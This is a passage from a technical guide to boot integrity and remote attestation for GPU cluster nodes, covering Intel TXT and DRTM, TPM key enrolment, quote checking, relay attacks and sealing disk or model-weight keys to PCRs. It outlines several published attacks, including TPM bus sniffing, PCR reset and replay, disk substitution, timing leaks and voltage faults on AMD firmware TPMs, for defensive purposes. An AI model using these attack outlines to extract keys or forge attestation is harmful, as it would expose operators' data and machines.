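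Intel's remedy was an SMM Transfer Monitor (STM), a small hypervisor that confines the SMM code. No STM was available at the time, and Intel expected computer makers or BIOS vendors to write one. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska asked why anyone should trust these companies to write a secure STM if their SMM code was unreliable. Intel answered that an STM could be more generic than SMM code and change less often, so a few well-audited versions might serve many machines. The argument is reasonable, but in 2011 the researchers still found no STMs in use.

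Other attacks exploited errors in SINIT itself. The Register (2009) reported one that affected five Intel chipset families. It made SINIT misconfigure the protection against device access, so a device could alter the hypervisor after launch.

*Attacking Intel TXT® via SINIT code execution hijacking* (Wojtczuk and Rutkowska, 2011) showed that SINIT trusted the length field of a table supplied by the firmware. An attacker could use this to run code inside SINIT after the TPM had recorded SINIT's genuine hash but before SINIT measured the kernel. The code could then record the hash of an approved kernel and start a different kernel.

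The flaw also gave access to SMM memory, so an attacker could plant code there and then perform a clean launch with a corrected SINIT. Rejecting the vulnerable SINIT's hash at the verifier would not have stopped this, so Intel issued new microcode that blocks the old modules and asked computer makers to prevent BIOS rollback. Intel published its advisory in December 2011, a little over four months after the report.

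Intel researchers later found two flaws, CVE-2019-0151 and CVE-2019-0152, that allowed code to run in SMM and in a signed TXT module. Pwnie Awards' *The 2020 Pwnie Winner For Most Under-Hyped Research* (2020) notes that the problem was in the processor, so servers were exposed even if their maker's SMM code had no flaws.

Newer designs confine SMM more tightly. Microsoft describes a supervisor that keeps SMM code out of memory it should not touch, and this protection requires a DRTM launch. Intel has a similar system that reports which memory regions the SMM code can access. Daniel Smith, one of the Linux patch developers, told Biesheuvel that a kernel could use this report to stop trusting the SMM code. But AMD does not support its SMM supervisor on servers, so operators of EPYC nodes must trust the SMM code even after a successful launch. Intel customers should ask whether their server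 model includes the protection, since it may not come with TXT.

### Support in 2025 and 2026

| Software | State of support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| tboot, for Linux and Xen | Available | Intel only |
| Linux Secure Launch on Intel | Version 16 of the patches, May 2026 | Not yet part of the standard kernel |
| Linux Secure Launch on AMD | Proposed patches | Waiting for the common code in the Intel patches |
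| Xen through TrenchBoot | Patches from May 2025, still under discussion in January 2026 | Not yet part of standard Xen |
| Windows Server 2022 | Available as part of "Secured-core" | Needs suitable firmware and settings |
| Arm servers | Planned | No Linux patches in the current series |

tboot is a program that the boot loader starts before the kernel or hypervisor. If TXT is missing or misconfigured, it starts the kernel without a measured launch, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The node then looks normal to its users, so the verifier must insist on the expected value in PCR 17.

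The TrenchBoot project is developing a replacement for tboot that also works with non-Intel processors. The project is building a kernel feature called Secure Launch and is also working on GRUB and iPXE. Philipson (2026), in *[PATCH v16 00/38] x86*, posted version 16, the latest, for Linux 7.0 in May. It adds more than 6,000 lines across 66 files. Philipson (2021), in *x86*, had posted version 3 almost five years earlier, so an operator should not plan a cluster on the assumption that the feature will be merged soon.

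DRTM is further off for nodes with NVIDIA's Arm-based Vera processors. In April 2025, *[PATCH v13 00/19] x86* described Arm's DRTM as still being specified, and by May 2026 Arm was only looking to build on the Linux work.

Microsoft requires a Secured-core Windows server to have DRTM, a TPM 2.0 and an IOMMU (the hardware that controls devices' access to memory). AMD machines also need memory encryption. In 2023, Lenovo Press listed third- and fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and two EPYC generations as certified in Lenovo servers. The certification is useful to Linux users too, because it shows that the server's firmware has supported a DRTM launch at least once, though not that Linux can perform one.

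TXT also works on recent cloud hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses it on rented physical machines in Google Cloud to measure the hypervisor beneath protected virtual machines.

### Whether to use it on a GPU cluster

DRTM would help most against an attack like Google's on PXE boot. Firmware normally locks SMM memory before it tries to boot from the network, so an attacker who controlled the rest of the firmware still could not forge the kernel's measurement. This protection would be valuable during the months server makers take to release a fix. DRTM is less certain to help against LogoFAIL, because LogoFAIL's code runs earlier and might reach SMM before the lock.

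The costs are considerable:

- **Boot complexity.** The launch needs a boot loader that supports it, so a node that starts a UKI directly from the firmware would need an extra program. A failed TXT launch can reset the whole server, and some failures require a full power cycle before the next attempt.
- **Firmware settings.** DRTM has to be on in every node's BIOS. It can also conflict with an older operating system. Microsoft warns that Windows Server 2019 may fail to start with Secure Launch enabled, and that the remedy is to turn DRTM off in the firmware.
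- **Device compatibility.** The boot software must turn off IOMMU address translation before a TXT launch, and the kernel has to set it up again afterwards. IOMMU settings can affect direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, so the operator should test both correctness and speed.
- **Maintenance.** A cluster that uses Secure Launch has to carry the patches through each kernel update and rebuild the GPU driver for the patched kernel.

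Operators of most Linux GPU clusters should probably wait to adopt DRTM until Secure Launch is in the standard kernel. Until then, prompt firmware updates, customised Secure Boot keys and a careful check of the ordinary PCRs offer more protection for the same work. DRTM is easier to justify on a few sensitive machines, such as key servers or hypervisor hosts, and on a uniform Intel cluster whose operator already maintains its own kernel. It is harder to justify on AMD servers because nothing confines SMM there.

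An operator who adopts DRTM should still check PCRs 0 to 7, since they identify firmware with known SMM flaws. Before the rollout, the operator should test one server of each model with repeated power cycles, a BIOS update and a full training job, then switch DRTM off in the BIOS and request attestation. The node will probably boot and run jobs as usual, but the verifier should refuse it.

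## Establishing which machine is answering, and obtaining a signed quote

The expected register values are not secret. Healthy nodes of the same model report nearly the same ones, and anyone with the node image can compute many of them. A compromised node could therefore send correct values copied from a healthy neighbour. A TPM's signature prevents this only if the verifier has confirmed that the signing key is in a genuine TPM and that this TPM is in the intended server. An attacker can run a TPM in software on a laptop and extend its registers with the measurements needed to produce the expected values.

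Confusing one genuine server with another also does harm. If the verifier mistakes a debugging node for a production node, it applies the wrong policy, and Keylime counts this as a way to make a node pass when it should fail.

### The endorsement key and its certificate

The TPM maker normally creates an endorsement key (EK) for each TPM during manufacture and issues a certificate for the key. According to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019), the certificate contains the public half of the key and details such as the TPM's manufacturer, model and version. The private half stays inside the TPM unless an attacker extracts it with one of the attacks described in the next section.

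The verifier reads the certificate from the TPM or downloads it from the maker, then follows the chain of signatures up to the maker's root certificate. The operator should get that root certificate directly from the maker, because if the verifier accepted one from the node, an attacker could create a whole chain for a software TPM.

A valid certificate chain shows that the EK belongs to a real TPM, but not which server contains it. Keylime explains that the Trusted Computing Group deliberately kept server information out of the certificate. The TPM standard requires a link between the TPM and its server before anyone trusts a quote, but has no built-in way to create that link.

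The EK normally can't sign quotes because it is a decryption key. *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016), the original Keylime paper, explains that restricting the EK to enrolment limits its exposure. The restriction also protects privacy, since a permanent signing key would let unrelated services recognise the same machine. The TPM therefore signs quotes with a separate attestation key (AK), which the operator can replace at any time. Some TPMs also have an EK that can sign and so certify an AK directly.

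### Enrolling an attestation key

The verifier, or a registration service working for it, has to establish that the AK is in the same TPM as the certified EK, usually through credential activation.

1. The node's TPM creates an AK. The node sends the public halves of both keys and the EK certificate.
2. The verifier checks the certificate chain and the AK's attributes. The AK must be unable to leave the TPM. It must also be "restricted", which prevents software from using it to sign a fake TPM statement.
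3. The verifier chooses a random secret and a random seed, and encrypts the seed to the EK. It also computes the AK's "name", a hash of its public key and attributes. From the seed and the name together it derives the keys that protect the secret.
4. The node passes the result to its TPM. The TPM decrypts the seed with the EK and takes the name from the AK that is actually loaded. It recovers the secret only if the name is the one the verifier used.
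5. The node proves that it has the secret, and the verifier records that the AK belongs to this EK. In Schear and colleagues' version, the node uses the secret to compute a keyed hash of its own ID.

A node that sends another server's EK certificate fails at step 4 because its TPM cannot decrypt the seed. A node that sends an AK made in ordinary software should fail there too, because no key in the TPM has that name.

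In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws that undermine this guarantee, both in all versions of its reference code up to 184. One, CVE-2026-6726, can make a TPM vouch for a key when only the public half is loaded. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026) warns that a local attacker with elevated privileges could obtain a credential for a false attestation key. The attacker would hold the private half and could sign any register values.

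The other flaw, CVE-2026-6727, is a timing leak in RSA decryption. An attacker who measures how long the TPM takes can work out a challenge meant for its RSA endorsement key (EK). The attack needs about one measured operation per bit. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a TPM that takes 100 milliseconds per operation. A deadline of 100 seconds then allows 1,000 operations, too few to recover half of a 2,048-bit message. Enrolling with an elliptic-curve EK avoids the problem.

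TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reports that AMD's TPM code has both flaws and that fixes had been available since May. Operators need to ask the makers of their other TPMs whether those have the same flaws.

The verifier can also protect itself without waiting for every TPM to get new firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes a different enrolment protocol with the same number of network messages. The verifier encrypts a one-time key to the EK, and the TPM uses that key to certify the AK. The certified statement contains two names for the AK, a plain one and a "qualified" one that includes its place in the TPM. If the two names are equal, the AK's private half is not in the TPM, and the verifier should reject the AK.

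This protocol also gives the verifier the TPM's firmware version, so the verifier can refuse TPMs with outdated firmware. Checking the version only at enrolment may not be enough, because an attacker might be able to reinstall old firmware on some TPMs.

### Requesting and checking a quote

To request a quote, the verifier sends a nonce (a random number it has never used before) and a list of PCRs. The TPM hashes the values of those registers together and signs the result with the AK. The signed statement also includes the nonce, the TPM's firmware version, its clock and a reset counter that goes up when the machine restarts. On the node, the request might look like this:

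`tpm2_quote -c ak.ctx -l sha256:0,2,4,7,11 -q "$NONCE" -m quote.msg -s quote.sig`

The node returns the signed statement and the event log, which the verifier replays against the signed hash.

| Order | What the verifier checks | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AK is the one on record for this server | Sending a quote from another machine |
| 2 | The signature is valid and the statement is a quote | Inventing or altering register values |
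| 3 | The nonce is the one just sent | Replaying a quote from before the compromise |
| 4 | The registers and hash algorithm are the ones requested | Leaving out the register that recorded the malware |
| 5 | The reset counter fits the server's history | Hiding a restart between two checks |
| 6 | The log replays to the signed values | Editing the log |
| 7 | The log entries match the reference values | Starting unapproved software that the log records |

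The verifier checks the signature before parsing the log because the log comes from a machine that an attacker may control. Otherwise, anyone who could reach the verifier could try to exploit a bug in the parser.

The reset counter can reveal restarts that the PCR values don't show. Suppose a node passes attestation with the counter at 41. An intruder starts it from a USB stick, copies the cache drives and then restarts it normally. The next quote has the expected PCR values, but the counter is at 43. If the operator's records show only one restart, someone should investigate. Any increase should also invalidate the previous result and the credentials that depended on it.

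### Tying the TPM to a server

By default, Keylime's software on the node generates a random ID or uses one the user supplies, and Keylime does not verify the node's identity. The operator has to add that check and can do so in several ways.

| Method | Who vouches for the link | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform certificate | Server maker | The server that left the factory with this TPM, and its components | Goes out of date when someone replaces parts |
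| Manufacturer's device identity (IDevID) | Server maker | A key in the TPM, with the server's serial number | The server model may not have one |
| Owner's device identity | Operator | A key in the TPM, with a name the operator chose | The operator must issue a certificate for every node |
| Inventory record | Operator | The EK found in this server on delivery | Depends on who recorded it, and how |

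A platform certificate refers to the TPM's EK certificate, so the operator can check that a server arrived with its original TPM. It also lists the server's components, which can help the operator detect a card that someone swapped during shipping.

A device identity is easier to use day to day because the verifier can read the server's name or serial number from a certificate. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* points out that an owner can rotate and revoke its own device certificates without involving the TPM maker.

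The manufacturer's certificates don't record a server's position in the cluster, so the operator needs an inventory that links the EK to a serial number, a rack and a switch port. The best time to record the EK is on delivery, before the server joins any shared network. A technician can start the server from the operator's own image, read the EK, and compare the serial number with the label on the case. If the manufacturer supplies platform certificates, the operator should check them at the same time. It makes sense to require these certificates in the purchase contract, since they may be hard to obtain later.

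### The relay attack

Suppose an intruder controls node A, which has an altered boot loader, and node B is healthy. When the verifier sends A a nonce, A forwards it to B. B's TPM signs a quote with the expected values, and A returns it as its own. The nonce is fresh, the signature is genuine and the log matches, so A passes if the verifier accepts any enrolled AK, but not if it accepts only A's own.

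However, A can also claim to be B. The AK is then the right one, and the key server may send B's credentials to A. This works if B's attestation software answers requests from anyone on the network, so that software should respond only to the operator's verifier. The remaining defences help in different circumstances:

- **Encrypting the credentials to a key in B's TPM.** A receives the message but can't read it.
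- **Binding the network session to a TPM key.** B's TPM holds the private key for the encrypted connection, and the AK certifies that key. A cannot set up the connection without B's help.
- **Putting a hash of the session key in the quote.** This is weaker, because a TPM signs whatever extra data the caller supplies. If B's software accepts that data from A, the quote will match A's session.

All three fail if the intruder also has root on B, because B's TPM will then decrypt or sign on A's behalf. Restricting the key to approved PCR values does not help if the intruder broke in after a clean boot.

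SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a connection and found that none prevented relay attacks. They studied a related technology, protected areas inside processors, so the result does not apply directly to TPMs, but it does suggest caution.

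A time limit is unlikely to reveal a relay. Schear and colleagues report that a single TPM signature takes 500 milliseconds or more, and forwarding a message within a data centre usually adds less than one millisecond.

Network isolation is probably the most useful defence during provisioning. In the provisioning design above, a starting node cannot reach other nodes, so A has no route to B. The verifier can also check that the request came from the switch port listed for that server. The BMC and any network card with its own processor need the same isolation, or A could forward the challenge through them.

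### Replacing a mainboard

A new mainboard usually comes with a new TPM, and so with a new EK. To the verifier, the repaired server is an unknown machine using a known server's name, which is also how an impostor would look. The verifier should therefore never accept a new EK automatically, even if its certificate is valid. A safer procedure is:

1. Before the repair, remove the server from service, revoke its AK and credentials, and mark its old EK as retired.
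2. After the repair, keep the server isolated and repeat the firmware and Secure Boot set-up for a new machine.
3. Read the new EK from the operator's own image and check its certificate. Have a second person compare the serial numbers with the repair ticket.
4. Update the inventory, enrol a new AK and run a full attestation. Any disk keys sealed to the old TPM need their recovery keys.

Retiring the old EK matters because the old board still has a genuine TPM with a valid certificate. If the board goes to a repair depot while its EK is still in the inventory, whoever has the board could try to pass it off as the original server.

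Replacing a server's board does not always replace its TPM. On a DGX B200 the TPM is a separate module, so a technician could move the old one to the new board. The EK would then match the inventory even though the board, and perhaps its firmware, had changed. With a firmware TPM in the processor package, the EK may stay with the processor. The operator should test one server of each model to see which part carries the EK.

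### RSA, elliptic curves and post-quantum keys

Most TPMs in use have RSA or elliptic-curve keys. Schear and colleagues used 2,048-bit RSA for both the EK and the AK. The Trusted Computing Group has required elliptic-curve support in TPMs for PCs since 2015, and elliptic-curve EK certificates since 2020, so many current servers should offer a choice between RSA and elliptic-curve keys.

Version 185 of the TPM specification, which the Trusted Computing Group announced in March 2026, adds two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM can be used for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys. *wolfTPM Adds Post Quantum Support for the SealSQ QVault TPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes SEALSQ's chip as one of the first with such algorithms in hardware. *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) announced software support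 for a second chip in November.

A vendor's claim that a TPM is "post-quantum" needs checking. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) reserves "PQC-ready" for TPMs that meet version 1.07 of the group's PC profile. "PQC-upgradable" means a secure firmware update can bring the TPM up to that level. The update process must also resist quantum attacks, since an attacker who could forge an update could replace the TPM's firmware. In August 2026 the group did not yet have a certification programme for these TPMs.

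On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not mention TPMs, so it does not establish whether their RSA or elliptic-curve keys are affected. It excludes the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, from the affected cryptography.

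Even without knowing which algorithms are affected, operators can prepare by recording the algorithms that each server model's TPM supports, using `tpm2_getcap algorithms`, and asking the maker about upgrades. If an update adds a new type of EK without a certificate, operators may be able to use the old EK once to establish trust in the new one. They have to do this while the old EK is still trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group suggests this method for moving from RSA to elliptic curves, preferably in a trusted environment, and expects the move to ML-KEM to be similar.

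## Locking disk and model keys to the boot state, and attacks on the TPM that holds them

A quote lets a verifier decide whether a node should receive its keys. The TPM can also do a simpler check by itself, releasing a key only if the machine booted as expected. Many laptops unlock their disks this way without a password. On a cluster, this could protect a boot disk or a local cache of model weights while the server is off.

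### Sealing a key and getting it back

Sealing a secret means encrypting it so that only one TPM can decrypt it, and only under conditions the owner chose. A TPM has little storage of its own, so the encrypted secret normally stays outside it (Jacob, Werling et al., *faulTPM*, 2023).

On Linux, the secret usually unlocks a disk encrypted with LUKS (Linux Unified Key Setup). A volume key encrypts the data, and a header at the start of the disk contains several key slots, each holding a copy of the volume key encrypted with a different secret. One slot can serve the TPM and another a recovery key. When an operator enrols the TPM, systemd's tool generates a random 256-bit secret, uses it as the passphrase for a new slot, and seals it with the TPM.

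The sealed object contains its conditions as a single hash. For a condition on PCRs, the TPM computes it roughly as follows:

policy = H(Z || C || L || H(V))

Z is 32 zero bytes, C is the code of the TPM command that checks PCRs, L is the list of registers, and V is their values joined end to end. An unseal with PCRs 7 and 11 then works like this:

1. The initial file system reads the sealed object from the disk header and loads it into the TPM. The TPM decrypts it with a storage key that never leaves the TPM, so another TPM would fail at this step.
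2. The software opens a policy session, for which the TPM keeps a running hash that starts at zero.
3. The software requests a check of PCRs 7 and 11. The TPM reads its own registers and updates the running hash with the formula above.
4. The software requests the secret. The TPM returns it only if the running hash equals the one in the object.
5. The secret opens the key slot, and the kernel uses the volume key to read the disk.

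Any program with access to the TPM can unseal the secret while the registers have the right values, because the TPM does not identify the program making the request. An intruder who gains root after a clean boot can therefore often unseal it. The UAPI Group suggests using PCR 11 to tie a policy to one phase of start-up as well as to a kernel. If the policy accepts only the value from the initial file system phase, the TPM will refuse later requests.

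### One kernel update and one dbx update

Suppose a node starts a UKI signed with the operator's key. One week the operator installs a new kernel with the same signer, which changes PCRs 4 and 11. The next week a dbx update changes PCR 7. The outcome depends on which registers the operator chose:

| Key bound to | After the kernel update | After the dbx update | What else could unseal the key |
|---|---|---|---|
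| PCR 7 | Opens | Stays locked | An old UKI with the same signer |
| PCR 4 | Stays locked | Opens | The same boot files with Secure Boot off |
| PCR 11 | Stays locked | Opens | Any program, if Secure Boot is off |
| PCRs 4, 7 and 11 | Stays locked | Stays locked | Little besides the approved boot files |
| No PCRs | Opens | Opens | Any operating system started on that server |

Sealing a key to PCR 11 alone is weak for the same reason as sealing it to PCRs 8 and 9 alone. The register can still be zero when an unapproved boot program starts, so the program can fill it with the expected measurements. The key must therefore also be sealed to PCR 7 or PCR 4 to rule out such a program. PCR 7 alone is also weak on a conventional GRUB node, because no signature covers the initial file system and an attacker could replace it without changing PCR 7, then unseal the key.

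The manual page *systemd-cryptenroll(1)* recommends some combination of PCRs 7, 11 and 14. It advises against 0 and 2 because the certificates in PCR 7 should already cover the code measured into those registers. This is true of option ROMs but not of the mainboard firmware, which Secure Boot does not check. If a key is not bound to PCR 0, the TPM will also release it under an old firmware version with a known flaw.

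Before version 258, systemd's tools bound new keys to the current value of PCR 7 by default. They now bind keys to no PCRs by default because, according to the release notes, Secure Boot lists change at least as often as firmware. The tools still use a signed policy or a pcrlock policy (both described below) if they find the files for one. Otherwise, an operator who accepts the default gets a key that any operating system on that server can unseal.

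Binding to current values also complicates routine updates. The setup in Flatcar's *Setting up LUKS disk encryption* binds the disk key to seven registers. Its helper script removes the binding before each update and restores it two reboots later. Until then, the boot state does not protect the key. If an operator forgot to remove the binding before a dbx update on a cluster, every node's disk would stay locked at its next restart.

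### Approving values in advance

A signed PCR policy avoids this problem. The operator seals the key to a public key instead of to fixed PCR values, and the TPM accepts any set of values signed with the matching private key. The build system can calculate and sign the PCR 11 value for each new UKI with the tool described in Arch Linux's *systemd-measure(1)*. Another tool, `ukify`, puts the signature into the UKI, so the sealed keys on the nodes don't have to change.

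The command below binds a disk to the current PCR 7 and to any signed value of PCR 11:

`systemd-cryptenroll --tpm2-device=auto --tpm2-pcrs=7 --tpm2-public-key=pcr.pem --tpm2-public-key-pcrs=11 /dev/nvme0n1p3`

Kernel updates now cause no trouble, but a dbx update still locks the disk.

Signed policies are vulnerable to rollback attacks. Planas (2026), in *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption*, points out that an attacker can copy a kernel, its initial file system and the signature, wait until a flaw is found in that version, and then put the files back, because the TPM still accepts the signature. The operator can prevent this by changing the signing key and re-enrolling every disk, which is a lot of work for a large cluster.

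openSUSE now prefers systemd's pcrlock, which keeps the list of acceptable values in the TPM's own non-volatile memory. An update replaces the list, and the old kernel can no longer unseal the key. This needs a TPM feature from 2016. It also needs a recovery PIN that protects the list from other software. The main difficulty for a cluster is that each TPM has its own list, so every node has to update it before every change. systemd recommends pcrlock for PCR 7 and signed policies for PCR 11, which divides the work sensibly between the node and the build system.

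A recovery key is a long random passphrase in its own key slot. It unlocks the disk in any boot state, so the operator should find out why the TPM did not release the disk key before entering the passphrase. An altered boot loader would pass it to the attacker. The operator should use a different recovery key for each node, store the keys outside the cluster, and replace each one after using it. A cache of model weights needs no recovery key, because the operator can erase the cache and fill it again.

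### Sealing locally or asking a key server

The alternative is to keep the keys on a server that releases them after attestation. The node starts its initial file system and sends a quote to the verifier. If the verifier accepts the quote, the key server encrypts the disk key to a key in that node's TPM, and the TPM decrypts it.

The UAPI Group describes sealing a key to PCRs as forward-looking, because someone must predict the final register values, and attestation as backward-looking, because the verifier reads the event log after the boot. The verifier can apply rules to individual log entries, such as accepting any of three firmware versions or ignoring a serial number, so it can check PCR 0 without locking a disk after every firmware update. It can also refuse an old UKI as soon as the operator withdraws it, even though the UKI's signature is still valid.

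| Event | Key sealed in the local TPM | Key released by a server |
|---|---|---|
| Thief takes only the disk | Data stays encrypted | Data stays encrypted |
| Thief takes the whole server | The disk unlocks wherever the server starts | The server is out of reach and the operator can revoke the node |
| Operator reimages the node for another use | Old key slots keep working until someone erases them or clears the TPM | Operator withdraws the node's right to the key |
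| Network or key server fails | The disk still unlocks | The disk stays locked |

The best argument for a key server is that someone may steal a whole node. A stolen node with a sealed key boots its genuine system and unlocks its own disk, and the thief then has unlimited time to attack the running machine or its TPM. Sealing is most useful when the whole site restarts after a power failure. The key servers then have to unlock their own disks before they can help other nodes unlock theirs, so they need local sealing or a person with a recovery key.

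The right choice differs by what the key protects:

- **A boot disk** should contain the operating system and no weights, so its contents need protection against changes more than against reading. Local sealing with a signed policy is adequate, and the node can then start far enough to contact the verifier during an outage.
- **A cache of model weights** is worth much more to a thief, and a node that cannot reach the key server probably cannot join a training job anyway. The key server is the better choice. An even simpler option is a random key that the node creates at each start and never stores, at the price of refilling the cache. If 1,000 nodes each need 1 TB and the central storage delivers 1 TB per second in total, this takes about 17 minutes.
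- **A stateless node** has no disk to unlock, only credentials and model keys to obtain. A boot server could store sealed objects for it, since only the right TPM can open them, but it has to contact a verifier for admission anyway. Releasing the keys at that point is simpler.

An operator can also combine the two methods by deriving the disk key from one secret in the TPM and another on the key server. Someone who steals the node then still lacks the key server's secret. However, the disk stays locked if either secret is unavailable.

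### When the node unlocks the wrong disk

The PCRs normally record everything up to the initial file system, but not the disk it opens next. *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* (oddlama, January 2025) shows that an attacker can use this gap to defeat many automatic unlocking set-ups. With some preparation, ten minutes of physical access were enough. The article demonstrates the attack on Fedora with Clevis, a widely used unlocking tool, and on NixOS with systemd's tool.

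The attacker replaces the disk with one that has the same identifier, which is not secret, and a password the attacker knows. The genuine kernel and initial file system start, so the PCRs hold the expected values. The key from the TPM does not unlock the substitute disk, so the system asks for a password. The attacker enters it, and the operating system on the substitute disk starts. Its programs can unseal the real disk's key because the PCRs have not changed.

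Planas (2025), in *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption*, compares three remedies:

- The TPM can require a PIN as well. The attacker's system then cannot unseal the key, but somebody has to enter the PIN at every start.
- The policy can require PCR 15 to be zero, and the initial file system can extend that register with a measurement of the volume key as soon as a disk opens. By the time the substitute system runs, PCR 15 is no longer zero and the TPM refuses.
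- The initial file system can compare PCR 15 with the value expected for the real disk, and halt the machine if they differ. Only someone with the real volume key can produce that value.

openSUSE chose the third remedy. With pcrlock, systemd seals the recovery PIN under the same policy as the disk, so the second remedy would make an administrator type the PIN at each update. The third has its own complications. Three disks can open in six different orders, each with a different final value of PCR 15, so openSUSE added a service that fixes the order. The expected value also differs between nodes, which makes it awkward to include in a UKI that the whole cluster shares.

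The second remedy suits a cluster with centrally signed policies better, because every node starts with PCR 15 at zero and no node needs a PIN to accept a new image. If a node has several encrypted disks, opening the first one changes PCR 15, so the first disk can store the keys for the others. Limiting the policy to the initial file system phase of PCR 11 should help in the same way. The operator may have to turn on the volume key measurement, as Lacko and Švenda did on Fedora 43.

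The operator should also remove the password prompt and the emergency shell that opens when unlocking fails, since an unattended node rarely needs either. Locked racks help but may not be enough, because a BMC can attach a virtual drive over the network. An attacker with the BMC's password might use this to present a substitute disk without entering the building.

An attacker can also tamper with the header of the real disk. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes flaws in eight systems that protect virtual machines from their host. The LUKS header specifies the cipher, and one permitted option leaves the data unencrypted. An attacker who could write to the disk could select that option. The virtual machine then opened the disk with its proper key, reported no error and wrote its secrets in plain text. Trail of Bits had no evidence of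 real attacks, and seven of the eight systems had fixes by the end of October 2025. The eighth, Confidential Containers, did not yet use the affected code in production.

The same weakness could affect a physical node if a technician or storage server can alter its disk, even when a key server releases the key correctly. Measuring the volume key would probably not reveal the tampering, since the attacker can leave that key unchanged. Trail of Bits recommends copying the header into protected memory, verifying the copy with a keyed checksum, and opening the disk with the verified copy. If that is impractical, the node can check each setting in the header or include the header in its measurements. Updating cryptsetup, the disk encryption software, is not enough, because version 2.8.1 still accepts the unencrypted option for the data itself.

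### Reading the connection to a discrete TPM

A discrete TPM is a separate chip from the processor, and sigma star's *TPM on embedded systems pitfalls and caveats* (2026) lists LPC, SPI and I2C as the usual buses connecting them. By default, the TPM returns an unsealed secret over the bus unencrypted, so anyone who attaches a recording device and lets the machine boot normally can read it. A PCR policy does not prevent this, because the PCRs hold the expected values throughout the attack.

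Researchers demonstrated TPM sniffing on the older LPC bus many years ago and later on Windows laptops. Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* compared Windows with five Linux tools and found that the software rarely encrypted its communication with the TPM. *From SPI Sniffing to Keys* (Lewczak, 2025) describes a more recent test by the security company Securitum, which recorded about 25 seconds of SPI traffic during one start-up of a small PC with a current Infineon TPM and recovered the disk password that Clevis had protected.

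In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0714* (2026) listed the same weakness in industrial computers from Moxa. The advisory says the attacker needs to open the device and keep it for some time, which a thief who has stolen a server can do. The TPM of a DGX B200 is on a removable module, so its connection is probably easier to reach than that of a chip soldered to the board.

Encrypted sessions prevent an attacker from reading the secret by passively listening to the connection between the software and the TPM. The software sends the TPM a random salt, encrypted so that only the TPM can decrypt it. Both sides derive a session key from the salt, and the TPM encrypts the secret before returning it. According to Planas, systemd adopted encrypted sessions early, while Clevis, as far as he knew, was still vulnerable. The software must also confirm that the public key it uses belongs to the right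 TPM, or a device inserted into the connection could pose as the TPM.

### Resetting the TPM and replaying measurements

Encrypted sessions do not protect the measurements that the firmware sends during boot. In the demonstrations that Lacko and Švenda cite, researchers reset a discrete TPM while the processor kept running, then extended its registers with the measurements of a healthy boot. The TPM then unseals a disk key or signs a quote for whatever system is running.

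Jacob and colleagues summarise related work from 2018 by Han and colleagues, who found two ways to reset and forge PCRs when a machine goes to sleep. One used a bug in tboot, the Intel TXT loader, which they patched. The other came from an unclear part of the TPM 2.0 specification, and they reported it to Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and Asus. Cluster nodes rarely need to sleep, so disabling sleep in the firmware is an easy precaution.

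Attested release has an advantage over sealing here because the verifier may detect the extra reset from the quote's reset counter, while the release of a sealed key depends only on the register values.

### Timing leaks

A TPM can leak its keys without anyone touching the hardware. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi et al., 2020) measured how long TPMs took to create elliptic-curve signatures, found that the time depended slightly on secret numbers used in signing, and calculated the private key from these timings. The attack needed about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes on Intel's firmware TPM. On a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics, it needed almost 40,000 signatures and about 80 minutes, although the chip had a security certificate that was supposed to cover such attacks.

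The attack recovered a signing key, not a sealed disk key. If an attacker recovered an attestation key this way, they could sign any register values on any computer, and a key server would send them its secrets. Intel and STMicroelectronics fixed the leaks with firmware updates. The researchers found no exploitable leak in the Infineon and Nuvoton chips they tested.

The RSA timing leak from August 2026, described in the previous section, affects more than enrolment. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) warns that the attacker could also decrypt session salts and keys encrypted for import into the TPM. This matters to a key server that delivers disk keys in import form. With the salt, anyone who recorded an encrypted session might later be able to read it. The attack needs privileged access to the TPM on the running machine.

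CERT/CC lists both Intel and AMD as affected by this leak and by the false-key flaw disclosed with it. On 12 August it still listed the status of Infineon, Nuvoton, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and NVIDIA as "unknown", so the notice does not show that discrete chips are safe.

### Voltage faults on AMD firmware TPMs

A firmware TPM runs as a program on another processor, so it has no exposed bus to read. On AMD machines, it runs on the security processor, which also checks the firmware. Jacob and colleagues attacked that processor by briefly lowering its supply voltage as it verified AMD's root key, which made it accept their own key and run their code. The equipment cost about $195, and attacking a new machine took them two to three hours.

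The attackers' code extracted a secret that is unique to each processor and protects the TPM's stored data. With this secret, they could decrypt the TPM's entire contents and open sealed objects without satisfying any PCR policy. Because the secret never changes, repeating the attack required only reading the mainboard's flash chip again and decrypting the data, which took about 15 minutes in total. Someone in a repair depot could therefore extract a server's secret and use it to steal the server's keys much later.

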